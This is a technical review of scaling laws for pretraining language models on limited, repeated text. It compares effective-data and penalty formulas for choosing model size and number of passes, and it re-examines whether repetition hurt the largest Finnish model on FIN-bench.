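R² is the share of the variation in loss between runs that the law explains. All three versions explain most of it, while a law with no discount explains only 14%. The versions differ in how they divide the harm between the repeated text and the size of the model, and the data do not settle which division is right. A developer who puts k = 15 into the ordinary Chinchilla law, without the discount on parameters, will therefore underestimate the harm. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes, the text discount alone predicts a loss about 0.2% higher than with fresh text,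 and adding the parameter discount raises the prediction to about 0.7%. The measured gap was 0.5%.

### What the four-pass rule covers

The common advice that four passes are safe comes from these comparisons at equal computation. Up to about four passes, neither the loss nor the task scores differed much from those of models trained on fresh text. Galactica, a family of models for scientific text, had been trained earlier, in 2022, with 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens, but without a model trained on fresh text for comparison.

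The rule compares repeated text with fresh text, so a developer who has no more fresh text need not stop after four passes. By the formula, a fifth pass will usually still improve the model. Eight passes over 1 billion tokens are worth 2.9 billion more fresh tokens than four passes, although they take twice the computation.

The evidence behind the rule is also narrow. Muennighoff and colleagues used English text from both C4 and OSCAR and did not test a smaller language. They kept almost all training settings fixed, including dropout and weight decay, both at 0.1, and warned that the value of extra passes may depend heavily on such settings. For example, they expected a higher learning rate to make returns diminish sooner. The models they compared all had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the results provide little evidence about models with far more or far fewer tokens per parameter.

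The formula also cannot describe a run in which the loss starts to rise, because it can only flatten out as R grows. Some models that made 44 passes reached their lowest loss partway through training and then got worse, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss. The researchers therefore left out most such runs and fitted k to the remaining 182. They argued that a developer could avoid the problem by stopping earlier or using a smaller model. They also tried a formula that allowed the loss to rise, but it overestimated the value of the early repeats.

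This matters most for the smallest languages. Oepen and colleagues made 31 passes over their Basque text, which is between the 14 passes at which these English models were still learning and the 44 at which some had failed. A developer who repeats text that many times cannot rely on the formula to warn of overfitting.

### Whether the ceiling is the same for every model

The formula uses one value of k for every corpus and model, but two later studies found that k varies. To test their theory, Yan and colleagues trained language models with 300 million parameters for 100 passes on corpora of 0.2 to 2 billion English tokens, and trained one more on 200 billion fresh tokens for comparison. The effective data fell to 75% of the tokens processed after about 4 passes on the smallest corpus and nearly 6 on the largest.

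With k = 15, the formula puts that point at about 11 passes for every corpus. The measured models benefited less from repetition than it predicts, and larger corpora could be repeated more times. The comparison is not exact, because Yan and colleagues kept the learning rate constant in these runs to match their theory, whereas developers normally lower it towards the end of training.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted a more flexible law. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, with up to 120 billion further tokens of repeated or paraphrased text. They searched for good values of the learning rate and weight decay, which they found by trial at two model sizes and adjusted at the others. Their effective-data formula is the same, except that k depends on the run:

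k = c × (U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

Here c is a fitted constant. A version with a single k for all runs predicted the loss about 40% less accurately. For a model of 600 million parameters with 20 unique tokens per parameter, their law gives a k of about 4, so the ceiling is about 5U instead of 16U. They also extrapolated the law to larger models and calculated how many passes would capture 90% of the possible gain. The answer was four only for models of about 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter.

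The same experiments compared repetition with rephrasing. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, as questions and answers, tables or other formats. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the best achievable result came from rephrasing for models below about 50 million parameters, and from plain repetition for models above about 190 million. At 600 million parameters, repetition was clearly better once the model had more than about 8 unique tokens per parameter. Below that, as is usual for a small language, neither had a clear advantage. So a developer of a model that size has little reason to try rephrasing before more passes over the original text, at least with a rewriting model this small.

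### Measuring the value directly

A fitted law gives the value of a repeated token only indirectly, because it depends on the shape that the researchers chose for the formula. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it by comparing runs. They trained a model for R passes over U tokens, and then trained models of the same size for one pass on different amounts of fresh text. From these they worked out U_eq, the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss as the repeated run. The fresh-token equivalence is:

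(U_eq − U)/(D − U)

The value of a repeated token is the gain from repetition, measured in fresh tokens, divided by the number of repeated tokens. A value of 1 means repeats were as good as fresh text, and 0 means they added nothing. A negative value means a single pass would have given a lower loss.

One of their examples is a model of about 59 million parameters that made two passes over 25 billion tokens. Its loss was 1.0308 bits per byte, compared with 1.0296 after one pass over 50 billion fresh tokens. On the curve of fresh-text runs, its loss corresponds to 46.2 billion tokens, so each repeated token was worth (46.2 − 25)/(50 − 25) = 0.85 of a fresh one. The curve is so flat here that a change of 0.002 bits per byte in either direction, about the difference between two runs that differ only in their random starts, would move this figure to 0.63 or 1.12. Any single figure for a second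 pass is therefore rough, but the pattern over many runs is more reliable.

Their main experiment had 175 runs on English web text, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, budgets of 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 passes. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text at every budget. The values diverged as the passes increased:

- At 5 training tokens per parameter, the average repeated token was worth about 0.9 after two passes, 0.6 after four, and zero or less after eight.
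- At 300 training tokens per parameter, it was worth about 0.9 after two passes and still about 0.65 after eight.

The formula with k = 15 gives 0.80 after eight passes at any budget, which is too high even for the best-trained of these models. These values are also averages over all the repeated tokens, so the last pass is worth less than the average. In a separate experiment with 1 billion unique tokens and a 59-million-parameter model, repeated tokens were worth 0.95 on average after two passes and 0.81 after four. The third and fourth passes must have averaged about 0.74.

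These measurements are compatible with the 0.5% gap in loss after four passes. Chai and Xiong estimate that at 20 tokens per parameter, four passes give a loss only about 0.01 bits per byte higher than fresh text would, although the average repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one after about four or five passes. Loss falls so slowly with more text that a model can lose a good deal of effective data with little increase in loss.

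The direct method also shows that repeating text can leave a model with a higher loss than a single pass. The effective-data formula can't predict this, because it never puts the effective data below U, however little a repeated token is worth. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss. When they replaced the discount with a separate penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of extra passes and shrinks as the number of unique tokens per parameter rises, the typical error over all 175 runs fell from 13% to 3%.

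The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of the training budget on the value of repeated tokens. Qin and colleagues found that the value falls as tokens per parameter increase, and Chai and Xiong found that it rises. One possible reason is that Qin and colleagues inferred the value from a fitted law, and small errors in the fitted loss become large errors in effective data where the curve is flat. When Chai and Xiong tried the same approach on their own runs, the trend disappeared. Qin and colleagues also used weight decay of up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used neither weight decay nor dropout. Chai and Xiong's direct measurements are better evidence about the trend, but they probably overstate the harm for a developer who uses weight decay. They also cover only small models and measure only loss.

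The number of useful passes also depends on the type of text. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources, including web pages, books, Wikipedia and computer code. Loss fell on every source up to four or eight passes. By 16 passes, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Loss generally rose more on sources with more predictable tokens. A small-language corpus of mostly formulaic text, such as legal notices or weather reports, may therefore tolerate fewer passes than these English averages suggest.

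A developer could measure the curve for the target language with small models, but extrapolating from them is risky. Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models 2 to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8%, many times the 0.5% difference between four passes and fresh text. Chai and Xiong found a similar problem when they applied one of their formulas to corpora 5 to 20 times smaller than those they had fitted it to. It predicted that 12 passes would beat one, but 12 were worse in all four tests. Test runs are more informative if they use about as many unique tokens per parameter as the planned model and the same number of passes.

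## Choosing model size and number of passes

Training takes about 6 × N × R × U operations. With a fixed corpus and a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the model size must halve the number of passes. The 20-token rule gives the split for fresh text. Repetition adds a penalty that grows with both model size and the number of passes, and researchers have disagreed about which to reduce.

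### Why larger models overfit sooner

A larger model has more parameters in which to memorise particular sentences, so repeating the same corpus starts to add more memorising than learning after fewer passes. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) reports that *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* found larger models more prone to overfitting on small repeated corpora.

Chai and Xiong trained eight models, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same 1 billion English tokens, with a separate run for each number of passes. The 127-million-parameter model reached its lowest loss at about 15 passes, and the 2-billion-parameter model at fewer than 4. After 32 passes, the largest model's loss was 0.50 bits per byte higher than after one pass. The loss of the three smallest models had not clearly risen even after 64 passes.

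The effective-data formula cannot represent this, because it can only flatten out and it applies the same discount to small and large models. The Chinchilla law has a similar limitation. It adds separate terms for model size and amount of text, so it implies that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuning weight decay and the number of passes to limit overfitting. The difference in loss between the smaller corpora and the largest one still widened as the models grew.

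### The discount on surplus parameters

Muennighoff and colleagues dealt with model size by discounting parameters in the same way as repeated text. They first calculate N₀, the best model size for a single pass over the unique text, which is about 0.051 × U with their constants. A model larger than N₀ then counts as having only N' effective parameters:

N' = N₀ × [1 + m × (1 − e^(−(N/N₀ − 1)/m))]

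The fitted value of m is 5.31, so N' cannot exceed 6.31 × N₀. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, N₀ is 51 million parameters and the limit on N' is about 320 million. Under this law, models of 2 billion and 5 billion parameters would reach almost the same loss on that corpus.

The constant for repeated text was 15.4, so surplus parameters lose their value sooner than extra passes do. Muennighoff and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on more passes. In their test with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations, the model their law recommended had 27% fewer parameters than the one the Chinchilla law recommended, and it reached a lower loss. Based on the operation count, their model had roughly 6.4 billion parameters and trained for ten passes, while the Chinchilla one had 8.7 billion and trained for seven. For Galactica, which had been trained with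 120 billion parameters for 4.25 passes, their law recommended 40 billion parameters and nearly 13 passes.

Under the law, surplus parameters have no effect on the loss, but in the experiments they raised it. After one pass over 100 million tokens, models with more than 2 billion parameters had a clearly higher loss than models with 200 million to 1 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the simpler formula because they expected better settings to prevent the rise.

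### The penalty law

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token at full value and add a separate cost for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(R × U)^b + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla law with all training tokens treated as fresh. The last term is a fitted constant P times the number of passes after the first, divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, so it is zero for a single pass.

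This form comes from fitting the Chinchilla law to 60 single-pass runs and using it to predict the loss of repeated runs as if all their text were fresh. The measured loss minus the predicted loss is the loss added by repetition. This added loss was larger for larger models and smaller corpora, and each extra pass increased it by more than the last.

Under this law, the loss has a minimum. Each pass lowers the text term a little less than the one before, while the penalty keeps rising. For a given model and corpus, another pass stops helping when the two changes cancel:

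b × B/(U^b × R^(b+1)) = P × N/U

Solving for R shows that the best number of passes is proportional to N^(−1/(1+b)). The fitted b is 0.43, so doubling the model's size cuts the best number of passes by about 38%.

The law also has two fuller forms. One raises N/U to a fitted power, which came out at 1.05 and changes little. The other has four fitted constants, and its penalty is:

3.27 × 10^−7 × (R − 1)^1.675 × (N/U^0.6355)^1.345

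In this form, doubling the number of extra passes multiplies the penalty by 3.2, doubling the number of parameters multiplies it by 2.5, and doubling the number of unique tokens divides it by 1.8. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million unique tokens, the penalty adds 0.135 to the loss.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted three formulas to the loss in their 81 repeated runs. The effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation, the simplest penalty 95% and the four-constant form 99%. They then fitted the same formulas to runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, which they had not used in developing the law. On those runs, the formulas explained 84%, 94% and 96% of the variation, respectively.

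The constants carry over less well. In the simplest form, P was 0.023 on their own runs and 0.0029 on the older ones, about an eighth as large, so the best number of passes was higher in the older runs. There, a model of 146 million parameters did best with 59 passes over 100 million tokens, whereas the four-constant penalty gives about 10. The two groups used different architectures, tokenizers and training settings, and the older runs used dropout. The text itself matters less, since P changed by only 5% when Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a more strictly filtered English corpus.

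The law agrees much better with Chai and Xiong's runs on 1 billion tokens, although the two groups used different optimizers and corpora. The table shows the number of passes that gave the lowest loss in those runs and the number the four-constant law predicts, counting all of each model's parameters.

| Model size | Best number of passes, measured | Best number of passes, penalty law |
|---|---|---|
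| 127 million | 15.3 | 14.4 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 3.1 |

### The test with 500 million tokens

A law that fits past runs well can still lead to a poor choice of configuration, so Lovelace and colleagues also tested the recommendations. For a corpus of 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, they worked out the best configuration under each law and trained all three models. They reported perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The table also uses the four-constant law to split the predicted loss into its parts.

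| Law that chose the model | Parameters | Passes | Size term | Text term | Penalty | Predicted perplexity | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 21.1 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.7 | 19.34 |
| Penalty law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 18.5 | 17.73 |

The largest model processed 1.5 billion tokens, while the smallest processed 5 billion. The largest model's text term is much worse, but its lower size term and much lower penalty make up for this.

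With half the computation, the three recommendations were much closer, at 18.95 for the Chinchilla law, 18.65 for the effective-data law and 18.48 for the penalty law. A developer who followed either of the older laws would therefore have got a worse model by doubling the computation.

The gain in perplexity did not fully extend to other tasks. On 19 language tasks, the 2.2-billion-parameter model averaged 1.34 bits per byte, better than the 1.38 and 1.40 of the two models compared with it. But a 700-million-parameter model trained for five passes had reached 1.30 with half the computation.

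Larger models also stop helping eventually. With 3 × 10^19 operations, the best configuration under the law was 5 billion parameters and two passes, but that model's perplexity was 18.16, worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model's. The fitted constants put the lowest possible loss for this corpus at around 1 billion parameters and four passes, but these runs suggest that this model size is too small. The law ranked the configurations correctly at each amount of compute but is less reliable for predicting when more compute stops helping.

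### Why the older law favoured smaller models

Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflicting advice to the Chinchilla constants in the older law. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted those constants to 54 results that DeepMind reported for C4, the English corpus both groups used, and then kept them fixed. But DeepMind had used a different tokenizer and different training code. These constants explain only 71% of the variation among the older study's 29 single-pass runs, which a Chinchilla law should fit well because no text is repeated. Refitted to those runs, the law explains 99%.

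The refit nearly removes the discount on parameters. The constant m rises from 5.31 to about 3,294, which makes N' practically equal to N for any realistic model. The discount had mostly been correcting an error in the base law. Without the discount, the recommended model for 25 billion unique tokens changes from smaller than the one the Chinchilla law gives to larger.

This explains the fitted advice, but the smaller model in the test on 25 billion tokens reached a lower loss. The refitted laws predict nearly equal losses for the two models. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, the simplest penalty law predicts a loss 0.005 lower for the smaller model, and the four-constant form predicts a loss 0.003 higher. The two models in that test had about three or four unique tokens per parameter. In the test on 500 million tokens, all three models had less than one,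 and the choice of model changed perplexity by 13%. The dispute therefore matters most to developers whose corpus is very small for their budget.

Results from other languages also suggest that surplus parameters do harm only in combination with repetition. Akimoto, Miyagawa and Oyamada (2026), in *M³ Scaling Law*, trained models on Japanese, Indonesian and Swahili web text, and cut down the Japanese and Indonesian corpora to imitate scarcity. They calculated each Japanese model's effective number of parameters from its loss. With one or two passes, this number was only a little below the actual number, even for models well above the best single-pass size. With more passes, the gap grew faster and began at smaller sizes. They therefore made m depend on the number of passes, with m infinite at one pass. They had only one run per setting, but a constant m would discount large models even on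 entirely fresh text, and the refit also contradicts such a discount.

### The cost of repetition as one variable

Chai and Xiong reached a similar penalty without relying on a fitted base law. They compared each repeated run with a run of the same model on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss, in bits per byte, depended on a single variable:

z = (R − 1) × N/U

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07

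N includes the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and can hold half the parameters of a very small model. For a 500-million-parameter model trained for four passes over 1 billion tokens, z is 1.5 and the extra loss is about 0.03 bits per byte. With eight passes, z is 3.5 and the extra loss is about 0.08.

They also calculated a critical number of passes, at which the average repeated token is worth half as much as a fresh one:

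critical passes = 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives about 4 passes at 5 training tokens per parameter and between 10 and 11 at 300. Because D depends on the number of passes, a developer with a fixed corpus needs to replace D with R × U and solve for R, which gives about 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32. The critical number of passes is then 4.6 with 2 unique tokens per parameter and 9.5 with 20.

For the 127-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens, the critical number of passes is about 7, but the loss kept falling until about 15. The critical number is more useful as a sign that a larger model could make better use of the computation than as the point at which to stop training.

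### Why studies disagree about size

Some studies found that larger models tolerate fewer passes, while others found that size makes little difference. The variable z explains both results, because the effect of size depends on what the researchers kept constant as the models grew. Chai and Xiong ran all three kinds of experiment on English web text.

| Kept constant | Effect of a larger model on z | Result |
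|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens (1 billion) | Rises with N | The best number of passes fell from 15.3 to 3.6 between 127 million and 2 billion parameters |
| Unique tokens per parameter (2.5) | Falls slightly | The best number of passes stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Training tokens per parameter (20), with half the tokens from text repeated eight times | Falls slightly | The extra loss fell from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters |

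In the last two experiments, z falls slightly because the embedding table is a smaller share of a larger model. On computer code, the best number of passes at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew.

The first row applies to a developer choosing a model for one small language, because the corpus does not grow with the model. A larger model then needs fewer passes. The second row is useful for planning because it means a small test model can stand in for a large one if the developer shrinks the corpus in the same proportion.

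The ratio of unique tokens to parameters also helps to judge existing models. Oepen and colleagues trained models for 31 passes over Basque text to compare text collections, and these models had about 1.5 unique tokens per parameter. That ratio falls between those of two English models trained on 1 billion tokens, one with 511 million parameters and one with 1 billion. Both English models did best at 4 to 8 passes. After 32 passes, the smaller model's loss was only 0.009 bits per byte below its single-pass loss, and the larger model's loss was 0.19 above its own.

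### Two different optima for the same corpus

For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong calculated that 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes give the lowest loss. Lovelace and colleagues recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes for a corpus of that size, but their budget was about eight times larger than the 2.6 × 10^18 operations that Chai and Xiong's optimum takes. At the smaller budget, the four-constant penalty law gives about 210 million parameters and four passes, close to Chai and Xiong's optimum.

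The two formulas disagree mainly about whether more computation still helps. In Chai and Xiong's fitted formula, any further computation raises the loss, however the developer divides it between size and passes. Size and extra passes count equally in its penalty. Since N × R is constant on a fixed budget, trading passes for size barely changes z, so a larger model does little to avoid the penalty. In the four-constant law, extra passes have a higher exponent than size, so the same trade reduces the penalty and further computation can go into a larger model.

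Larger models did better in the measurements. Chai and Xiong's formula is based on models of 23 to 361 million parameters with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 2.2-billion-parameter model had 0.7. Even within their range, the lowest loss they measured near 500 million unique tokens came from their largest model, with four passes. For 1 billion tokens, the formula puts the optimum at 297 million parameters and 5.6 passes. In their separate experiment on exactly 1 billion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.964 bits per byte after four passes, compared with 0.999 at best for the 252-million-parameter model. A developer with spare computation should not treat 164 or 297 million parameters as an upper limit.

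### A procedure, with a choice for 1 billion tokens

The following steps use the laws to narrow the options and small test runs to choose between them.

1. Count the unique tokens with the planned tokenizer, after removing duplicates, and set the number of operations available. Dividing the operations by 6 × U gives N × R.
2. List the combinations of size and passes that fit this product, from about 2 to 8 passes. The penalty law suggests where to start.
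3. Train small models with the same number of unique tokens per parameter as the planned model, for each number of passes on the list. Give every run its own complete training schedule, because checkpoints taken partway through one long run can rank the options wrongly.
4. Keep the two or three best options, and compare them at full size if the budget allows.
5. Weigh the gain in loss against the cost of running the finished model, which grows with its size.

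Chai and Xiong's experiment covers most of the options for a corpus of 1 billion tokens, about a third the size of the Basque text in HPLT 3.0. The table groups their runs by computation and gives the loss in bits per byte. The last column shows the four-constant penalty law's recommendation for the same budget.

| Operations | Best measured run | Next best run | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 127 million, 4 passes (1.032) | 252 million, 2 passes (1.035) | 200 million, 2.5 passes |
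| 6 × 10^18 | 252 million, 4 passes (1.007) | 127 million, 8 passes (1.018) | 330 million, 3 passes |
| 1.2 × 10^19 | 511 million, 4 passes (0.994) | 252 million, 8 passes (0.999) | 550 million, 3.6 passes |
| 2.4 × 10^19 | 1 billion, 4 passes (0.979) | 2 billion, 2 passes (0.989) | 1.1 billion, 3.7 passes |
| 4.8 × 10^19 | 2 billion, 4 passes (0.964) | 1 billion, 8 passes (1.001) | 3.2 billion, 2.5 passes |

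Four passes gave the lowest loss at every level of training computation, so extra computation should go into a larger model. With 1.2 × 10^19 operations, a developer would choose about 500 million parameters and four passes. A model of 250 million parameters trained for eight passes is a reasonable alternative, because its loss is only 0.005 higher and it takes half as much computation to run once trained. With four times the training computation, a developer could train a 2-billion-parameter model with a loss 3% lower. The 20-token rule would allow only 50 million parameters for a single pass over this corpus. The models in the table are 2.5 to 40 times larger, and training them takes at least about ten times as much computation.

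Testing the number of passes on the target language takes little computation. For a planned model of 500 million parameters, the test model would have 50 million parameters and train on 100 million unique tokens, which keeps the ratio at 2 unique tokens per parameter. Each test run takes a hundredth of the computation of a full run with the same number of passes. Testing 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 passes would take about 6% as much computation as the final four-pass run.

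It is much riskier to train a small model on the full corpus and reuse its best number of passes for a larger model. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on specialised English corpora of 100 million tokens, mixed with general web text that made up a fifth of the training tokens. When they trained a 520-million-parameter model for the number of passes that had worked best at 80 million parameters, its loss was above the best result by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text.

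One research team got better results by training models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters with several numbers of passes and tracking how the loss for each number changed with model size. They extended these trends to the larger model and kept the three most promising numbers of passes. On both corpora, and at both 200 and 520 million parameters, those three included the best of the seven numbers tested. The team estimates that this method takes about 66% less computation than testing all seven at 520 million parameters.

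The experiment also shows that published constants are a poor substitute for such tests. In Chai and Xiong's results on 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes is about 4.5 × (U/N)^0.51, which would give 2 passes for 100 million tokens (U) and 520 million parameters (N). But Wang and Kanamori found that 8 passes worked best on the medical text and 12 on the legal text, though the general web text in their mixture may have reduced overfitting.

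The fits cover a limited range. The repeated runs behind the penalty law used models of 25 to 500 million parameters, 50 to 800 million unique tokens and at most 16 passes, so even a corpus of 1 billion tokens is slightly outside their range. Chai and Xiong's formulas for z and the critical number of passes come from models of 23 to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and at most 16 passes. Their experiment on 1 billion tokens reached 2 billion parameters, but with one run per combination and without weight decay or dropout. All of these runs used English text. For corpora of tens of billions of tokens, the main direct evidence on how to divide a budget between model size and passes is a single comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues on 25 billion tokens, where the two choices gave similar results.

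## The Finnish and Norwegian models: did repetition weaken the largest ones?

The best-known case from a smaller language involves models much larger than the English models used to fit these laws. Luukkonen and colleagues trained seven Finnish models from scratch on tens of billions of tokens, and the largest scored below the second largest on a Finnish test. They suspected that repetition was the cause, and the drop later helped to persuade a Norwegian team not to build a larger model. The evidence that repetition did harm is weak, because the drop is smaller than the test's margin of error and the largest model predicted Finnish text slightly better than the second largest.

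### How often the models read each source

The seven models range from 186 million to 13.3 billion parameters. The two largest, which the team calls 8B and 13B, have 7.5 and 13.3 billion. Every model processed 300 billion tokens, which is about 1,600 per parameter for the smallest model, 40 for the 8B and 23 for the 13B. Even the 13B processed enough tokens to meet the 20-token rule, but most of them were repeats.

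Each model made 7.9 passes over the 38-billion-token corpus. The lead developer, Luukkonen, explains in his master's thesis, *Pretraining Large Language Models for Finnish* (2025), that his group chose this many passes because it had taken part in the study by Muennighoff and colleagues. That study found that training for several passes works when text is scarce.

Because of oversampling, the number of readings differed from source to source.

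| Source | Weight within a pass | Times read in training | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two web collections, e-books, newspaper sites, discussion forums | 1 | about 8 | 72% |
| Parsebank, an older web collection | 1.5 | about 12 | 23% |
| News archives of the broadcaster Yle and the agency STT | 2 | about 16 | 3% |
| Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books | 3 | about 24 | 2% |

Each model therefore trained on an ordinary web page about 8 times and on a Wikipedia article about 24 times. Luukkonen writes that the team noticed the figure of 24 only after training.

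The real counts are probably higher for many web pages. The team removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, and its two main web collections, mC4 and CC-Fi, both come from Common Crawl. After cleaning, 65% of the page addresses in mC4 also appeared in CC-Fi. In a sample of these shared pages, 73% of the five-word sequences in the mC4 version were also in the CC-Fi version. If the shared pages are of typical length, nearly half of the mC4 text had a copy in CC-Fi, and the models read that half about 16 times. Removing those copies would reduce the unique text from about 34 billion tokens, counting each source once, to about 30 billion, and the models would then have read the average token about 10 times. Parsebank also drew partly on Common Crawl, so the overlap may be larger.

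All seven models were trained on the same mixture of text, so the high number of repetitions alone cannot explain why only the largest one performed worse than a smaller one. For repetition to be the cause, it would have to harm a 13-billion-parameter model more than an 8-billion-parameter one.

### The drop on FIN-bench

To compare the models, Luukkonen and colleagues built FIN-bench, a set of 3,919 Finnish test examples. Most come from BIG-bench, a large English collection of tasks for language models. The team translated the questions by machine, corrected them by hand and removed those that relied on American culture. This last step removed about 40% of the questions in the task on popular misconceptions. A program generated the arithmetic questions. The team also made three new tasks, on analogies, emotions and paraphrases.

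Each model answered the questions with zero, one, two or three solved examples in the prompt. The overall score is the average accuracy across tasks, so a task with 60 questions counts as much as one with 1,923. Scores generally rose with model size and the number of solved examples. The best earlier Finnish model scored 38.5%, and the best new model beat it by more than 10 percentage points.

However, the score fell consistently across the test settings between the 8B and the 13B. The developers suggested that the cause may be overfitting, with too many parameters and training steps for so little unique text, and cited Muennighoff and colleagues' work on repeated data. They concluded that the 8B might be their most capable Finnish-only model, and estimated that about 10 billion parameters may be the limit for models of this type in languages with about as much text as Finnish.

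In his thesis, Luukkonen calls the overfitting hypothesis plausible because the models trained on Wikipedia 24 times. But the sources repeated that often supplied only about 2% of the training tokens. How the repeats are distributed matters a little. Chai and Xiong gave two groups of models the same number of repeated tokens and the same amount of unique text. In one group, half of the training tokens came from text that the model trained on twice, and in the other, a third came from text that it trained on four times. Concentrating the repeats raised the loss by 0.004 bits per byte. The test used models of 45 million parameters, but a loss increase that small would be hard to notice on FIN-bench.

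### The scores task by task

The team reported the original drop without a margin of error. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024), in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality*, a study of a later Finnish and English model, tested both Finnish models again with three solved examples and published the score for each task. The table combines those scores with the number of questions in each task. The last column is the standard error of the difference between the models, which measures how far the difference would typically move if the task had drawn a different set of similar questions. For a task with n questions on which the two models get fractions p and q right, the standard error is the square root of:

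[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n

| Task | Questions | 8B | 13B | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 130 | 40.0 | 36.2 | −3.8 | 6.0 |
| Arithmetic | 1,923 | 42.0 | 45.2 | +3.3 | 1.6 |
| Cause and effect | 153 | 66.0 | 69.3 | +3.3 | 5.3 |
| Emotions | 160 | 45.6 | 38.8 | −6.9 | 5.5 |
| Empirical judgements | 99 | 32.3 | 36.4 | +4.0 | 6.7 |
| General knowledge | 70 | 51.4 | 40.0 | −11.4 | 8.4 |
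| Intent recognition | 693 | 51.4 | 58.2 | +6.8 | 2.7 |
| Misconceptions | 134 | 51.5 | 45.5 | −5.9 | 6.1 |
| Paraphrase | 200 | 49.5 | 45.5 | −4.0 | 5.0 |
| Sentence ambiguity | 60 | 48.3 | 53.3 | +5.0 | 9.1 |
| Similarities | 76 | 68.4 | 69.7 | +1.3 | 7.5 |
| Average | | 49.7 | 48.9 | −0.8 | 1.9 |

The average fell by 0.8 points, less than half the standard error of the difference. The 95% interval runs from about 4 points worse to 3 points better for the 13B. This calculation treats the two models' answers as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true standard error is probably smaller. It would have to be about a fifth as large for a 0.8-point gap to be statistically significant. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. The team trained one model of each size, and a second 13B with a different random start would have scored somewhat differently.

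The 13B model scored higher on six of the eleven tasks. Only two differences reach twice their standard error, those in arithmetic and intent recognition (matching a request to its purpose). Both favour the 13B, and these two tasks have the most questions. The standard error for arithmetic is probably a little too low, because the FIN-bench score is an average over subtasks.

Most of the drop comes from general knowledge, a task of 70 simple questions such as how many legs a horse has. The 13B answered 28 correctly and the 8B 36. Without this task, the 13B has the higher average, at 49.8 against 49.5. The 13B also leads if every question counts equally, with about 1,789 correct answers out of 3,698 against about 1,706 for the 8B. Leaving out arithmetic reduces that lead to about 20 answers.

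Neither model did clearly better than guessing on four tasks: paraphrases, misconceptions and ambiguous sentences, which have two possible answers per question, and empirical judgements, which have three. These tasks add random variation to the average and almost no information about the models. On the other seven, the 13B is 1.1 points behind, which is still well within the noise.

The drop appeared whether the prompt included no solved examples or several, but this is weaker support than it seems because every comparison used the same questions and the same two models. A few questions that happened to suit the 8B would lower the 13B's score relative to the 8B's each time.

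### How well the two models predict and write Finnish

Overfitting should show in the validation loss. Luukkonen and colleagues tracked that loss for all seven models during training and found that each larger model reached a lower loss, as is normal. The curves were also stable, so a failed training run probably doesn't explain the 13B's score. Early test runs had failed repeatedly because of faults in software adapted for a different maker's processors, but the team fixed them before training the final models.

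Validation loss could make the larger model look better than it is if some held-out pages had copies in the training text, because a larger model memorises more. This is a real possibility, since the two web collections overlap so much. To avoid most of this problem, the models can be compared on a separate test. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues measured them on Finnish sentences from Flores-101, a set made for testing translation. The 8B reached a perplexity per character of 1.94 and the 13B 1.92, where lower is better.

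That gap is small but about as large as one would expect from the difference in size. It is 0.010 in loss per character, or roughly 0.06 per token, since the Finnish tokenizer averages about 6 characters per token. Because of rounding, the per-token gap could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.1. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that going from 7.5 to 13.3 billion parameters on fresh text lowers the loss by 0.03 per token. The comparison is only approximate, because the law's constants come from English and the Flores sentences differ from web pages, but it gives no sign that repetition cancelled the benefit of the larger size.

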